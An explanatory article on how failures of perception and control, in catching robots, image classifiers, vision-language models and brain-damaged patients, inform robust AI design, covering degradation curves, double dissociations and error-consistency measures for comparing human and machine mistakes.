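# How failures of perception and control inform the design of robust AI

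## What are failure modes, and what does it mean for a system to be robust?

A failure mode is a distinct, repeatable way in which a system stops doing its task. Its description includes the conditions that cause it and the effect that follows. Robustness is how well a system performs under a stated disturbance. Both ideas apply to living things and machines. Drivers misjudge distances in fog, hands overshoot their targets when sensory feedback is delayed, and image-recognition programs mislabel blurred photographs. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), neuroscience and robotics study such failures partly to understand the systems and partly to build better ones. How much that understanding helps them build better systems is an open question, because ordinary engineering and larger training sets also make machines more robust.

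### Perception and control

Perception turns sensory signals into an estimate of what is happening, and control turns that estimate into movement. Every movement changes what the senses pick up next, so the two form a loop.

*Reflex* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a humanoid robot trained to catch cardboard boxes that people throw to it. The robot has 29 motorised joints and a camera on its torso that records colour and depth. Its perception software condenses a short history of images and a record of the camera's motion into eight numbers that describe how the box is moving. Its control software combines those numbers with readings from the robot's body and sends a target position to each joint every 20 milliseconds.

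A thrown box arrives about one second after release, which leaves the controller time to send about fifty commands. Camera images reach the controller with a median delay of 69 milliseconds. A box moving at five metres per second travels about 35 centimetres in that time, so a robot that reached for its last recorded position would miss. The robot's arms also block the camera as the box comes close. But movement can also help perception. The humanoid footballer in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) turns its head and torso towards the side where the ball is leaving the picture, which brings the ball back into view.

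People have the same problem with noisier senses and longer delays, and psychologists have long disagreed about how a baseball outfielder solves it. On one theory the fielder predicts where the ball will land and runs there, which is feedforward control: issuing commands from a prediction. On the other the fielder watches the ball and keeps adjusting speed so that the angle of gaze follows a simple rule, which is feedback control: correcting a movement from sensed error. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated an ideal catcher with imperfect vision and a reaction delay, and both behaviours came out of the same calculation. Where the catcher has time to keep watching and the ball's flight is hard to predict, reacting is best. Where the delay takes up a large share of the flight and the prediction is good, predicting is best.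 (A forward model does a similar job for the body's own movements, predicting what a command will do before the senses report it.)

### Neural networks, policies and vision-language models

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. Nobody writes down the resulting rules. Developers hold back some data for a final test, but Freiesleben and Grote (2023) stress in *Beyond generalization* that a good test score predicts later performance only where the new data resemble the old. In one of their examples, a network matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during development, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs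 because the clinics had taken them in poor light.

A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent senses to what it does. The catching robot's whole chain from image to joint command is a policy. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o by sending it distorted photographs, each with an instruction to name the main object in one word from a list of sixteen. A wrong answer in that test doesn't affect the next photograph, whereas a wrong step by the robot changes the next image its camera records and perhaps whether the box is still within reach.

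### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as the event in which what a system delivers departs from what it should deliver. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, in the simplest case a broken part. On a catching robot, a loose camera mount would be a fault, an estimate that puts the box twenty centimetres too far left would be an error, and dropping the box would be a failure.

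The chain from fault to error to failure can stop early. A worn ankle joint is a fault, but it may have no effect until the robot has to step sideways. Many errors also never show in the robot's behaviour. For example, when a robot holds an object against its chest with both forearms, a small misjudgement may not matter because the arms and chest form a wide cradle.

Trained networks fit this scheme less well because they can fail even when every part is working. A gap in the training data can still count as a fault, because Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as whatever engineers judge or suppose to be the cause of an error. But engineers often have to guess at the cause, since a network has millions of weights and no written rules.

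Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends on how the designers defined the task. Jia and colleagues count a catch only if the robot supports the box at chest height, with a wrist on either side, for 0.6 seconds. In *Spatiotemporal Agility* (2026), a four-legged robot runs to catch a ball in a basket on its back, and a ball that lands in the basket counts as caught even if it bounces out. Because the definitions differ, comparing the two success rates would mean very little.

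A failure mode is a pattern of similar failures, so one dropped box is not enough to establish one. For a robot that catches boxes, Jia and colleagues record separately whether it stops the box, whether it then holds on, and whether it keeps its balance. A box that flies past and one that the robot stops but then drops both count as misses, but they need different fixes. GPT-4o has a very clear failure mode in vision. When Li and colleagues covered photographs with small patches cut from other pictures, the model's mistakes typically reflected the contents of the patches rather than the scene behind them.

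### Robust to what?

Lesne (2008) compared what physicists, engineers and biologists mean by "robustness" and argued that the meaning depends on the kind of disturbance the system has to withstand. Work on perception and control deals mostly with five kinds. Corruption is degradation that nobody has aimed at the system, such as blur, noise or low contrast. Deliberate attack uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually slightly, to make a model get them wrong. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) cites the well-known example of a small sticker that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. Unfamiliar conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data a system was trained on, as when a network that relies on grass to recognise cows is shown a cow somewhere else. People have no fixed set of training data, so the term needs a separate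 definition for them. Bodily damage, such as a jammed joint, and delay, such as a late camera image, matter most for machines that move.

Robustness to one disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another, even when both are of the same kind. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences against adversarial examples tend to work only for certain attacks.

Their own definition makes the dependence explicit. It has a target T (the thing that should stay stable), a modifier M (the thing that changes), a domain D (the range of changes under consideration) and a tolerance α (the largest acceptable loss). The target is robust if

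d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in D,

where Tₘ is the value of the target once the modifier has been set to m, and d measures the difference.

The catching trials can illustrate this definition. People caught 85% of boxes thrown from 2.5 metres, 68.3% from 5 metres and 28.3% from 7 metres. The robot caught 65%, 40% and 15%. Suppose the target is the catch rate, the modifier is the distance, and the tolerance is a loss of 20 percentage points. Over a domain of 2.5 to 5 metres, people lose 16.7 points, which is within the tolerance, and the robot loses 25, which is not. If the domain extends to 7 metres, both exceed the tolerance, with people losing 56.7 points and the robot 50. By that measure the robot seems slightly more robust, but only because its short-range catch rate was lower to begin with. It keeps 23% of that rate at 7 metres, while people keep 33% of theirs. Anyone who claims a system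 is robust therefore has to state how they measure loss as well as what the disturbance is.

There is also a limit to how much robustness we can demand. Suppose that whenever a classifier of handwritten digits answers "2", it must give the same answer for every image within some small fixed distance. Now suppose we change a 2 into a 7 a few pixels at a time, with each step shorter than that distance. Each image must get the same answer as the one before it, so the classifier must also answer "2" for the 7. Hornischer proves that if such gradual paths run between all realistic images, a classifier can satisfy the rule only by answering "2" for all of them or none of them. Any useful classifier therefore has to change its answer somewhere, and small changes to images near that boundary can change the answer. Hornischer considers letting the required distance vary from image to image, which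 he finds too weak, and a probabilistic version of the rule, which he finds more promising.

### Reading a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots performance against the strength of a disturbance. Suppose two image classifiers both label 90% of clean photographs correctly, and we then add fog to the photographs in five steps.

| Fog level | 0 (clean) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
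| System A, % correct | 90 | 82 | 74 | 66 | 58 | 50 |
| System B, % correct | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 46 | 20 |

System A shows graceful degradation, meaning its performance falls gradually as conditions worsen. System B's performance holds almost steady and then collapses between fog levels 3 and 4. The two systems have the same clean score and the same average over the five fog levels, 66%, so ranking them by either figure would produce a tie.

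The better choice depends on the weather. If the fog never passes level 3, System B is better at every level, by as much as 21 points. A tester who stopped at level 3 would choose System B and see no sign that it collapses in thicker fog. System A's users get some warning, because its mistakes become more frequent well before it is useless.

Real curves take both shapes, sometimes for the same network. Li and colleagues tested one large vision model on photographs redrawn as bent vertical lines, and its accuracy over five levels was 79.9, 70.1, 50.8, 36.1 and 19.4%. With a checkerboard of light and dark squares laid over the photographs, the same model scored 99.7, 98.4, 95.1, 90.7 and 56.6%. The second curve looks like a cliff partly because the levels are unevenly spaced. The shift in brightness is 125 to 150 units at level 4 and 150 to 255 at level 5, a much bigger step. With sixteen categories,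 blind guessing scores about 6%, so once accuracy falls that low, the curve cannot show any further damage.

Accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to accuracy on distorted ones. Two of the models that Li and colleagues tested scored 85.4 and 85.5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but averaged 36.4 and 47.1% across all the distortions. The clean test has far more categories than the distorted one, so the size of each model's drop means little, but the gap of almost eleven points between the two models on distorted images is meaningful.

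### From a failure to a design change

A failure can inform design in four ways, and most of them come up in the catching robot's story.

Designers can look for the source of a failure by comparing two systems, or one system under two conditions. On simulated throws from 5 metres, Jia and colleagues' robot caught 43% of boxes when it relied on its camera and 79.7% when it received the box's true position and motion. Better perception could therefore recover up to 36.7 of the 57 percentage points it was missing. Comparisons between people and machines work the same way, but they need more than success rates. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that two systems with equal accuracy may get different images wrong.

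Designers can borrow a mechanism from an animal or a person that copes where the machine fails. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, cite several attempts to defend networks against adversarial examples using ideas from the brain. They recommend copying selectively, because human brains have biases and blind spots of their own.

Designers can add the conditions that caused a failure to the training data. Training on far throws raised the robot's catch rate at 5 metres to 75.8%. Similarly, when Li and colleagues trained a model on their own distortions, its accuracy on the vertical-line images rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. They did this to check that the test was solvable, and they advise against it as a fix because the model had probably learned tricks specific to those distortions.

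Designers can also accept that a failure will happen, and build the system to detect it and limit the harm. The juggling robot in *Rapid On-Robot Learning for Dynamic Manipulation Skills* (2026) abandons an attempt when its cameras cannot find the ball it needs next, or when no possible arm movement would reach the catch. Stopping doesn't improve its juggling, but it prevents a motion that could damage the arm. Aircraft makers use the same approach with sensors. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?* describes a preliminary analysis of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which found that a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall and triggered an automatic system that pushed the nose down. Boeing later fitted all models with an alert that warns pilots when the sensors disagree.

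## Why might failures reveal more about a system than its successes?

Two systems can do a task equally well by different means, so we may not learn how either works from their successes. An aeroplane and a bird both stay in the air, for example. We would learn more about how they differ by studying the conditions that bring each one down.

A little probability makes the argument more exact. Suppose two explanations of how a vision system works, A and B, start out equally likely, and we then observe some behaviour E. The odds of A against B change by the factor

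P(E given A) / P(E given B).

Suppose two explanations of how an image recognition system works, A and B, seem equally likely. If both predict that the system will name 95% of clear photographs correctly, a correct answer on a clear photograph doesn't help us choose between them. But if A predicts failure on 80% of blurred photographs and B on only 20%, one failure on a blurred photograph makes A four times as likely as B, and one success makes B four times as likely as A. Failure on a completely black photograph wouldn't help us choose, because any system would fail on it. The useful tests are those where the explanations predict different results, which tends to happen near the point where a system starts to fail.

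### The boundary as a fingerprint

*Purposeful Failure in Artificial Life and Artificial Intelligence* (Sinapayen, 2021) builds a research method on the idea that failures reveal more about a system than its successes. An ant dropped on a hill in a bog could walk over every inch of the hill, but it would learn the hill's shape faster by finding the edge and following it. Researchers can similarly study a system by tracing the boundary between its successes and failures. Sinapayen calls this boundary a fingerprint, because systems that do a task in the same way should have similar boundaries, whether they are biological or artificial. Abrupt drops in performance are the best place to start because they are the easiest to notice. The boundary is harder to map in a system whose performance declines gradually.

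Failures can be evidence for or against the idea that two systems work alike. Adversarial examples fool networks but rarely fool people, and Sinapayen counts this against the idea that those networks see as brains do. However, a network trained to predict video frames responded to some of the same illusions as people. One shared failure is weak evidence of similarity, since two systems with quite different patterns of failure can still fail on the same item. A convincing match requires many items, so researchers measure error consistency, the degree to which two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies predict.

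Failures can reveal differences between systems that perform equally well under familiar conditions. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of one image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. On clean photographs the copies performed almost identically, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on clean photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The team found the same pattern in a medical model that reads retinal photographs. Two copies behaved almost identically on four familiar types of camera but clearly differently on a fifth that was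 absent from their training data.

D'Amour and colleagues compare training to solving a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many solutions fit, and training returns an arbitrary one. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) concludes that developers need further assumptions to choose the solution that will work on unfamiliar data.

These results support the fingerprint argument, but the 50 classifiers failed differently even though they had the same design and training data. Comparing two designs by their failures therefore requires several trained copies of each.

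### What brain damage can show

Neuropsychologists use failures to work out how a system divides into parts. They look for patients who have lost one ability to brain damage but kept another. A single patient isn't enough to show that the two abilities depend on separate parts. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk normally but struggles to run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

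In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a stronger test, the double dissociation. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) examines its history and logic. In this test, one patient fails the first task but manages the second, while another patient, with damage in a different place, does the reverse. The pattern is hard to explain by one task being harder, because each patient can do the task that the other fails.

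The classic pair are two women, DF and RV. After carbon monoxide poisoning, DF could no longer recognise objects by their shape, and she identified only 2 of 20 line drawings of common objects. RV, who had suffered strokes towards the upper back of the brain, identified all 20. In *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape* (1994), Goodale, Meenan and colleagues gave both women twelve smooth, irregular wooden shapes, based on templates from research on two-fingered robots.

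When researchers showed the patient DF two wooden shapes, she could not tell whether they were the same. Another patient, RV, was right 90% of the time when matching shapes faced the same way and 80% when one was turned. But when the women picked the shapes up between finger and thumb, DF chose stable grip points, much as a healthy volunteer did, while RV often chose unstable ones and corrected her grip only after touching the shape. Goodale and his colleague David Milner had already proposed that one visual pathway serves recognition and another guides action, and the two patients' results fitted that proposal well.

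The contrast has since become less clear. Hesse, Ball and Schenk (2014), in *Pointing in Visual Periphery*, suggest that DF may also have RV's disorder, because she misreaches for targets away from the centre of her gaze. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, accept that both of DF's pathways are damaged and that her grasping is modestly worse than normal. Milner and Goodale proposed the theory, so they have a stake in it. But the paper seems right on its main point, that across two decades of tests DF adjusted her grip to the width of blocks whose width she could not report at all.

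Even a perfect double dissociation would not prove that there are two systems. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce the same pattern. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), gives the example of one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who has the reverse pattern. By the usual reasoning, these cases would show that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts, when in fact they have only one.

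Malharin and colleagues produced a double dissociation in a small neural network. They trained ten versions of the network to link written words to meanings, made ten copies of each, and deleted connections at random from a single layer. Most of the 100 copies became worse at abstract words than at concrete ones, but some showed the opposite pattern. The damage impaired performance on both kinds of word, so these were differences of degree, but neuropsychologists often accept such differences as evidence too. Davies sensibly concludes that a double dissociation is ordinary scientific evidence, which supports separate systems only if they explain the whole body of findings better than the alternatives do.

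### Removing transistors from a known chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to something engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers. They simulated its 3,510 transistors, removed them one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might have mistakenly concluded that some of these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

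Jonas and Kording removed transistors from a simulated processor and found some that only one game needed. They call this finding "grossly misleading" because those transistors aren't specific to that game. They carry out simple operations such as addition, which any program can use, and a part that one game needs may be idle in another. Removals that caused no failure can also be misleading. The simulation covered only the start of each game, so a transistor that seemed useless might have been needed later in the game.

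The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game needed to start. They were misleading because "playing *Donkey Kong*" is a name for many operations running together, not a single function of the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Neuroscientists can rarely arrange such a simple test, and a brain may also reorganise itself after damage.

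This is a serious objection to inferring what a part does from what fails without it. It weakens the fingerprint argument much less, because that argument involves comparing whole systems, without any claim about their parts. But engineers can make the same mistake when they delete units from a neural network to find out what the units do.

### Failing a test without lacking the ability

A system can also fail because of what the test demands. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface.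 They apparently expect objects to fall, and poor control of their hands may explain the dropped toys.

DF's case contains a dispute of this kind. Thomas Schenk used a mirror to show her an object in a place where there was nothing to touch, and her grip no longer matched its width. He concluded that her visual control of grasping is impaired and that she normally uses touch to make up for it. Whitwell and colleagues reply that he tested a different ability, because reaching for something untouchable is a pantomime, which relies on the conscious perception of shape that DF lacks. Healthy people's grip also changed under those conditions, which gives the reply some support.

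Fair testing can also confirm a real gap. Firestone discusses a 2018 experiment in which nine image-recognition networks were trained to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine scored at or near chance. The people and the networks chose between the same two answers, the images were very plain, and even ducklings can manage similar tasks. On one of the problems, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. It would be hard to attribute that difference to the test, although the result applies to those networks and not to machine vision in general.

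### Defect, price or artefact

How an engineer should respond to a failure depends on whether it is a defect, a side effect of a useful design, or an artefact of the test.

D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. In use, the classifier would see the skin before any doctor had marked it. Because the ink did predict cancer in the training photographs, we should expect every copy of the model to learn to rely on it, so retraining on the same photographs would not help and the engineer has to change them. If only some copies fail, as with the pixelated images, the existing data already allow a better solution, and the engineer needs a test or a training constraint that selects it.

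Human eyesight shows how a failure can result from a trade-off. It is sharp in the centre but blurred and almost colour-blind towards the edge, so people misread signs in the corner of their eye. Firestone cites work in which networks with a similar sharp centre, or fovea, performed better on distorted images. If that benefit holds up, an engineer might copy the fovea and accept the blur, perhaps adding a camera that can turn. The misreadings themselves have no value, and if the engineer can eliminate them while keeping the whole benefit, the trade-off was unnecessary.

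An experiment by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, also in Firestone's review, found a difference between people and networks that was an artefact of how the test images were chosen. The team showed people and networks smaller and smaller pieces of photographs. People's accuracy collapsed below a certain size, while the networks' accuracy declined gradually, and the team inferred that people recognise objects in a fundamentally different way. But they had selected the pieces by testing people. When another team selected pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy collapsed just as sharply. In this case, an engineer should correct the test rather than the network.

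Many human failings are not worth copying on any of these readings. Sinapayen mentions networks that reproduce human bigotry, a result that is harmful and too unsurprising to teach researchers much. Memory limits are another example. People lose track of a sentence with several nested clauses, even though they know the grammar. There is no reason to build that limit into a machine with plenty of memory unless the limit improves something else.

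### From "it fails like this" to "build it like that"

An engineer might take patients DF and RV as a reason to give a robot one network for naming objects and another for grasping them. Their cases make this design worth trying, but they don't show that it will work. The engineer first needs a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as that grasping will survive a fault in the naming network. The engineer then builds one version of the robot with separate networks and another with a single shared network, using the same training data and the same total size. After damaging both versions to the same extent, the engineer measures how well each still grasps. If the shared network holds up equally well, the patients' cases may still be useful evidence about brains, but they give no reason to divide the robot's software.

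The comparison also has to rule out luck. If each design's scores vary as much as those of the classifiers on pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, then the difference between the averages of n trained copies of each design has a standard deviation of

2.4 × √(2/n).

With one copy of each design, the standard error of the difference between them is 3.4 points, so a three-point advantage could easily be chance. With ten copies of each, the standard error falls to 1.1 points, and the same advantage would be fairly convincing. Even then, the engineer should check that the separate networks outperform a simpler remedy, such as training the shared network with some of its connections switched off at random, and that they still do so under kinds of damage not considered in the design.

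## How can human and machine errors be compared fairly?

Suppose a person and a neural network each name the object correctly in 80 out of 100 photographs. Their equal accuracy doesn't show whether they missed the same 20 photographs or entirely different ones. If they missed the same ones, whatever makes a photograph hard for people probably makes it hard for the network too, but if they missed different ones, studying people would do little to help an engineer predict where the network will fail.

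Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people and networks image by image. They adapted Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure how far two people agree when rating the same things. Shared errors don't prove a shared method, since two computer programs can sort a list in different ways and return identical results. But two systems whose errors are unrelated probably work in different ways.

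### Error consistency

Error consistency uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Suppose two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that both get an image right is p₁p₂, and the chance that both get it wrong is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Their expected agreement is the sum:

expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

The observed agreement is the share of images on which both were right or both were wrong. The score is

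κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of 1 means the observers erred on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors were unrelated, and a negative score means they tended to err on different images.

For two observers at 80%, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84 images out of 100, the score is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The 100 images then divide up like this:

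| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 72 | 8 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

The person and the network share 12 of their 20 errors. With unrelated errors they would share about four.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a helpful way to interpret the error consistency score. When two observers are equally accurate, the score is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other if it answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, a network that copied half of the person's results would copy 10 of the person's 20 errors. It would also get a fifth of the other 10 wrong by chance, for a total of 12 shared errors.

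Geirhos and his co-authors tested sixteen convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, people had an average error consistency of 0.33 with each other. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.07 with people. The networks were much more consistent with each other. On line drawings, two networks of different designs scored 0.79. Engineers who combine several networks and let them vote will correct fewer mistakes if the networks make the same ones.

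### When the score misleads

Error consistency corrects for accuracy, but not completely. Suppose a person gets 75% of images right and a network gets 95%. Even if the person misses every image that the network misses, they disagree on 20% of the images, so their observed agreement can't exceed 0.80. The expected agreement is 0.725, and the highest possible score is therefore 0.075 / 0.275, or 0.27. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) includes a general limit for two observers whose accuracies differ by d:

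κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²).

When two observers' accuracies differ by 20 points, this limit is 0.62, but they can reach it only if those accuracies are 60% and 40%. When both accuracies are high, the true limit is much lower, as in the example.

A network that makes no errors scores 0 when compared with any person, because it has no errors to share. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) concludes that a model's score must fall towards 0 as its accuracy on distorted images nears 100%. A low score for a very accurate model may therefore mean only that it is better than people at the task.

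The score is also noisy. Klein and colleagues measured the noise by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test images at random, with repeats, and recalculating the score thousands of times. The middle 95% of these scores form a confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap between people and networks in the field's most widely used data.

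Geirhos and a larger team released those data, known as modelvshuman, in 2021. They contain human and model responses to pictures of 16 kinds of object under 17 types of distortion. Typically four to six people viewed each type, and each setting has 160 to 640 images. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the scores of the 52 models in the collection, every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. The broad ranking was fairly stable, with about 94% of pairs of models keeping their order in a typical resampling. People were also still clearly more consistent with each other than models were with people, which was the main finding. But on Brain-Score, a public ranking of how closely models resemble the brain, any of the top ten models on this measure could have been the second best.

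Klein and his co-authors recommend testing each observer on at least 1,000 images that are hard enough to keep accuracy around 75%, and certainly below 90%. Many published differences between individual models come from much smaller tests, so they are a poor basis for choosing a design.

### Giving the same wrong answer

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. If two networks both fail to recognise a bear, and one answers "cat" and the other "book", the score counts this as agreement. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, proposed a second measure, misclassification agreement, that distinguishes between wrong answers. It measures how often two observers gave the same wrong label to the images they both got wrong, and corrects for chance with the same formula as before. The expected agreement now comes from how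 often each observer used each label.

In the worked example, the person and the network both missed 12 images. Suppose they gave the same wrong label to six of these, and their labels would have matched on 10% by chance. Their misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.44. If they had never given the same wrong label, it would be −0.11, but their error consistency would be 0.5 in both cases.

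The team compares this with marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students keep choosing the same wrong answers, they may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be badly worded. The same doubt applies to images, because a blurred bear may look like a dog to almost any observer.

Misclassification agreement is often calculated from very few images. In the example, one more matching label would raise it from 0.44 to 0.54. The team also found many pairs of observers who scored high on one measure and low on the other, so neither measure is a safe guide alone. Some pairs failed on the same heavily distorted images but gave different wrong answers, while others seldom failed together on easier images but tended to give the same wrong answer when they did.

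### A difficulty scale built from human accuracy

Researchers also have to decide which distortions to compare. Blur and low contrast have no common unit, so the third level of one may be much harder than the third level of the other. Researchers must also define "out-of-distribution" in a way that works for people.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu and colleagues solved both problems by measuring each distortion by how far it lowers human accuracy. They took 14 sets of images from modelvshuman, which gave them 65 conditions, each a distortion at one strength, with four people per condition. They converted each person's accuracy a into a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out the values that bunch together near 100%. They then calculated Glass's delta, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

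Δ = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / (standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images).

On undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14 (about 89% correct) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A condition's score is its mean logit minus 2.14, divided by 0.28. If four people all scored 80% in some condition, their mean logit would be 1.39 and the condition's score would be −2.7. If they all scored 50%, the score would be −7.6. The scores share one unit because the divisor is the same for every condition. On this scale, one setting of a blurring filter is about as hard as one setting of a filter that keeps only fine detail, although the filtered images look nothing alike.

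The team then fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores, and four curves fitted best. They treat these as four regimes of difficulty:

| Regime | How people perform | How far people's errors agree |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | About as well as on undistorted images | Too few errors to compare wrong labels |
| Near-OOD | Moderately worse | They miss many of the same images and often give the same wrong label |
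| Far-OOD | Much worse, at rates that vary with the distortion | They agree less on which images are hard, and still less on the wrong label |
| Extreme-OOD | At the level of guessing | Hardly at all |

The difficulty of a condition predicted the pattern of people's errors much better than the type of distortion did. Many earlier studies averaged over all strengths of a distortion, and this result is a good reason not to. The team left the extreme regime out of its comparison with models because people were guessing there, so their errors had no pattern for a model to match.

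For the other regimes, people's agreement with each other provides a ceiling. The team averaged each model's error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average between people. A ratio of 1 means the model agrees with people as much as they agree with each other. The team tested 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, vision transformers (which split an image into patches and calculate how the patches relate), and vision-language models. The vision-language models were an older kind that learns to match pictures with captions, and most were versions of CLIP.

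In the near-OOD regime, vision-language models and convolutional networks matched people better than vision transformers did. In the far-OOD regime, vision-language models and vision transformers matched people about equally well, and both did better than convolutional networks. The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but this must be a slip, because the abstract, results, plotted rankings and discussion all agree on the order given here. Under strong blur and strong noise, the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero, which a test on mildly distorted images would not have revealed.

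The reason the families differ is less clear. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers learned from the same standard set of photographs, but the vision-language models differ from them in both training data and design. The team also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, among the transformers. The change in ranking between regimes is well supported, but the evidence doesn't show that the designs caused it.

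### How close newer models come to the human ceiling

Xu and her co-authors concluded that no model came close to the human ceiling, but the models they tested were several years old. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 commercial ones, on 80 solid black silhouettes of objects that ten people had also tried to name. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Thirty of those had a lower error consistency with people than people had with each other, typically about 78% of the human figure. The other four, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, matched or slightly exceeded the human figure.

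A model that exceeds the human average is not necessarily more human-like than people are. People make individual slips as well as shared errors, so a model that fails only on the images most people find hard may agree with each person better than people agree with one another. The result also rests on 80 images, far fewer than the recommended 1,000, and covers only silhouettes. Models that did well on one of the study's four tasks often did poorly on another. Still, the result shows that a model can combine high accuracy with human-like errors, at least on a simple task.

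The ceiling set by human agreement depends on how people take the test. *HumanVQA* (2026) compares 20 models with people who answered questions about pictures under controlled viewing conditions. The best models reached an error consistency of about 0.4 with the participants' consensus. One participant's consistency with the rest was 0.63 and 0.51 in two of the conditions, but only 0.37 and 0.39 when people saw the pictures briefly. A model at 0.4 would therefore seem well short of human agreement in the first two conditions, but level with it when viewing was brief.

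Some datasets lack a ceiling, the level of agreement between people against which to judge a model's agreement with them. On the distorted photographs in *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues found error consistencies of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. They collected only one human response per image, so we can't tell how well two people would have agreed on the same photographs.

### Gradual and abrupt decline

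Two 2026 studies use people's and networks' wrong answers to investigate how each loses accuracy. Both start from a confusion matrix, a grid showing how often an observer gave each label to each kind of object.

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) treats recognition as a form of compression. Someone who labels a photograph "dog" discards almost everything in it except what separates dogs from other things. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes the trade-off between rate, the amount of information the answers carry about the true category, and distortion, the average severity of the mistakes. Each level of distortion has a lowest possible rate, and plotting these rates against distortion gives a curve.

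The team used each confusion matrix to estimate how serious the observer treats each mistake as being, with rare confusions generally counting as more serious. They then calculated the curve and measured its slope, its curvature (how much the slope varies along the curve) and the area under it. High curvature should indicate a sudden rather than steady trade of information for errors.

One study compared people with 18 networks under 12 families of distortion. Several groups of networks had 1.3 to 2.2 times the curvature of people, and networks that could use only small patches of the image had about 29 times as much. CLIP was about as accurate as people but had significantly higher curvature. Vision transformers were the exception, with curvature that did not differ detectably from people's.

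Training on distorted images brought one group of networks closer to the human curve, but left them less accurate than people. Networks trained on one type of distortion, or on a mixture of noises, became more accurate than people, and their curvature fell below the human level, which means a smoother trade-off by the study's own measure. The team regards this as overshooting, but it may be an improvement for an engineer who wants graceful degradation, because resisting disturbance is a different goal from matching people.

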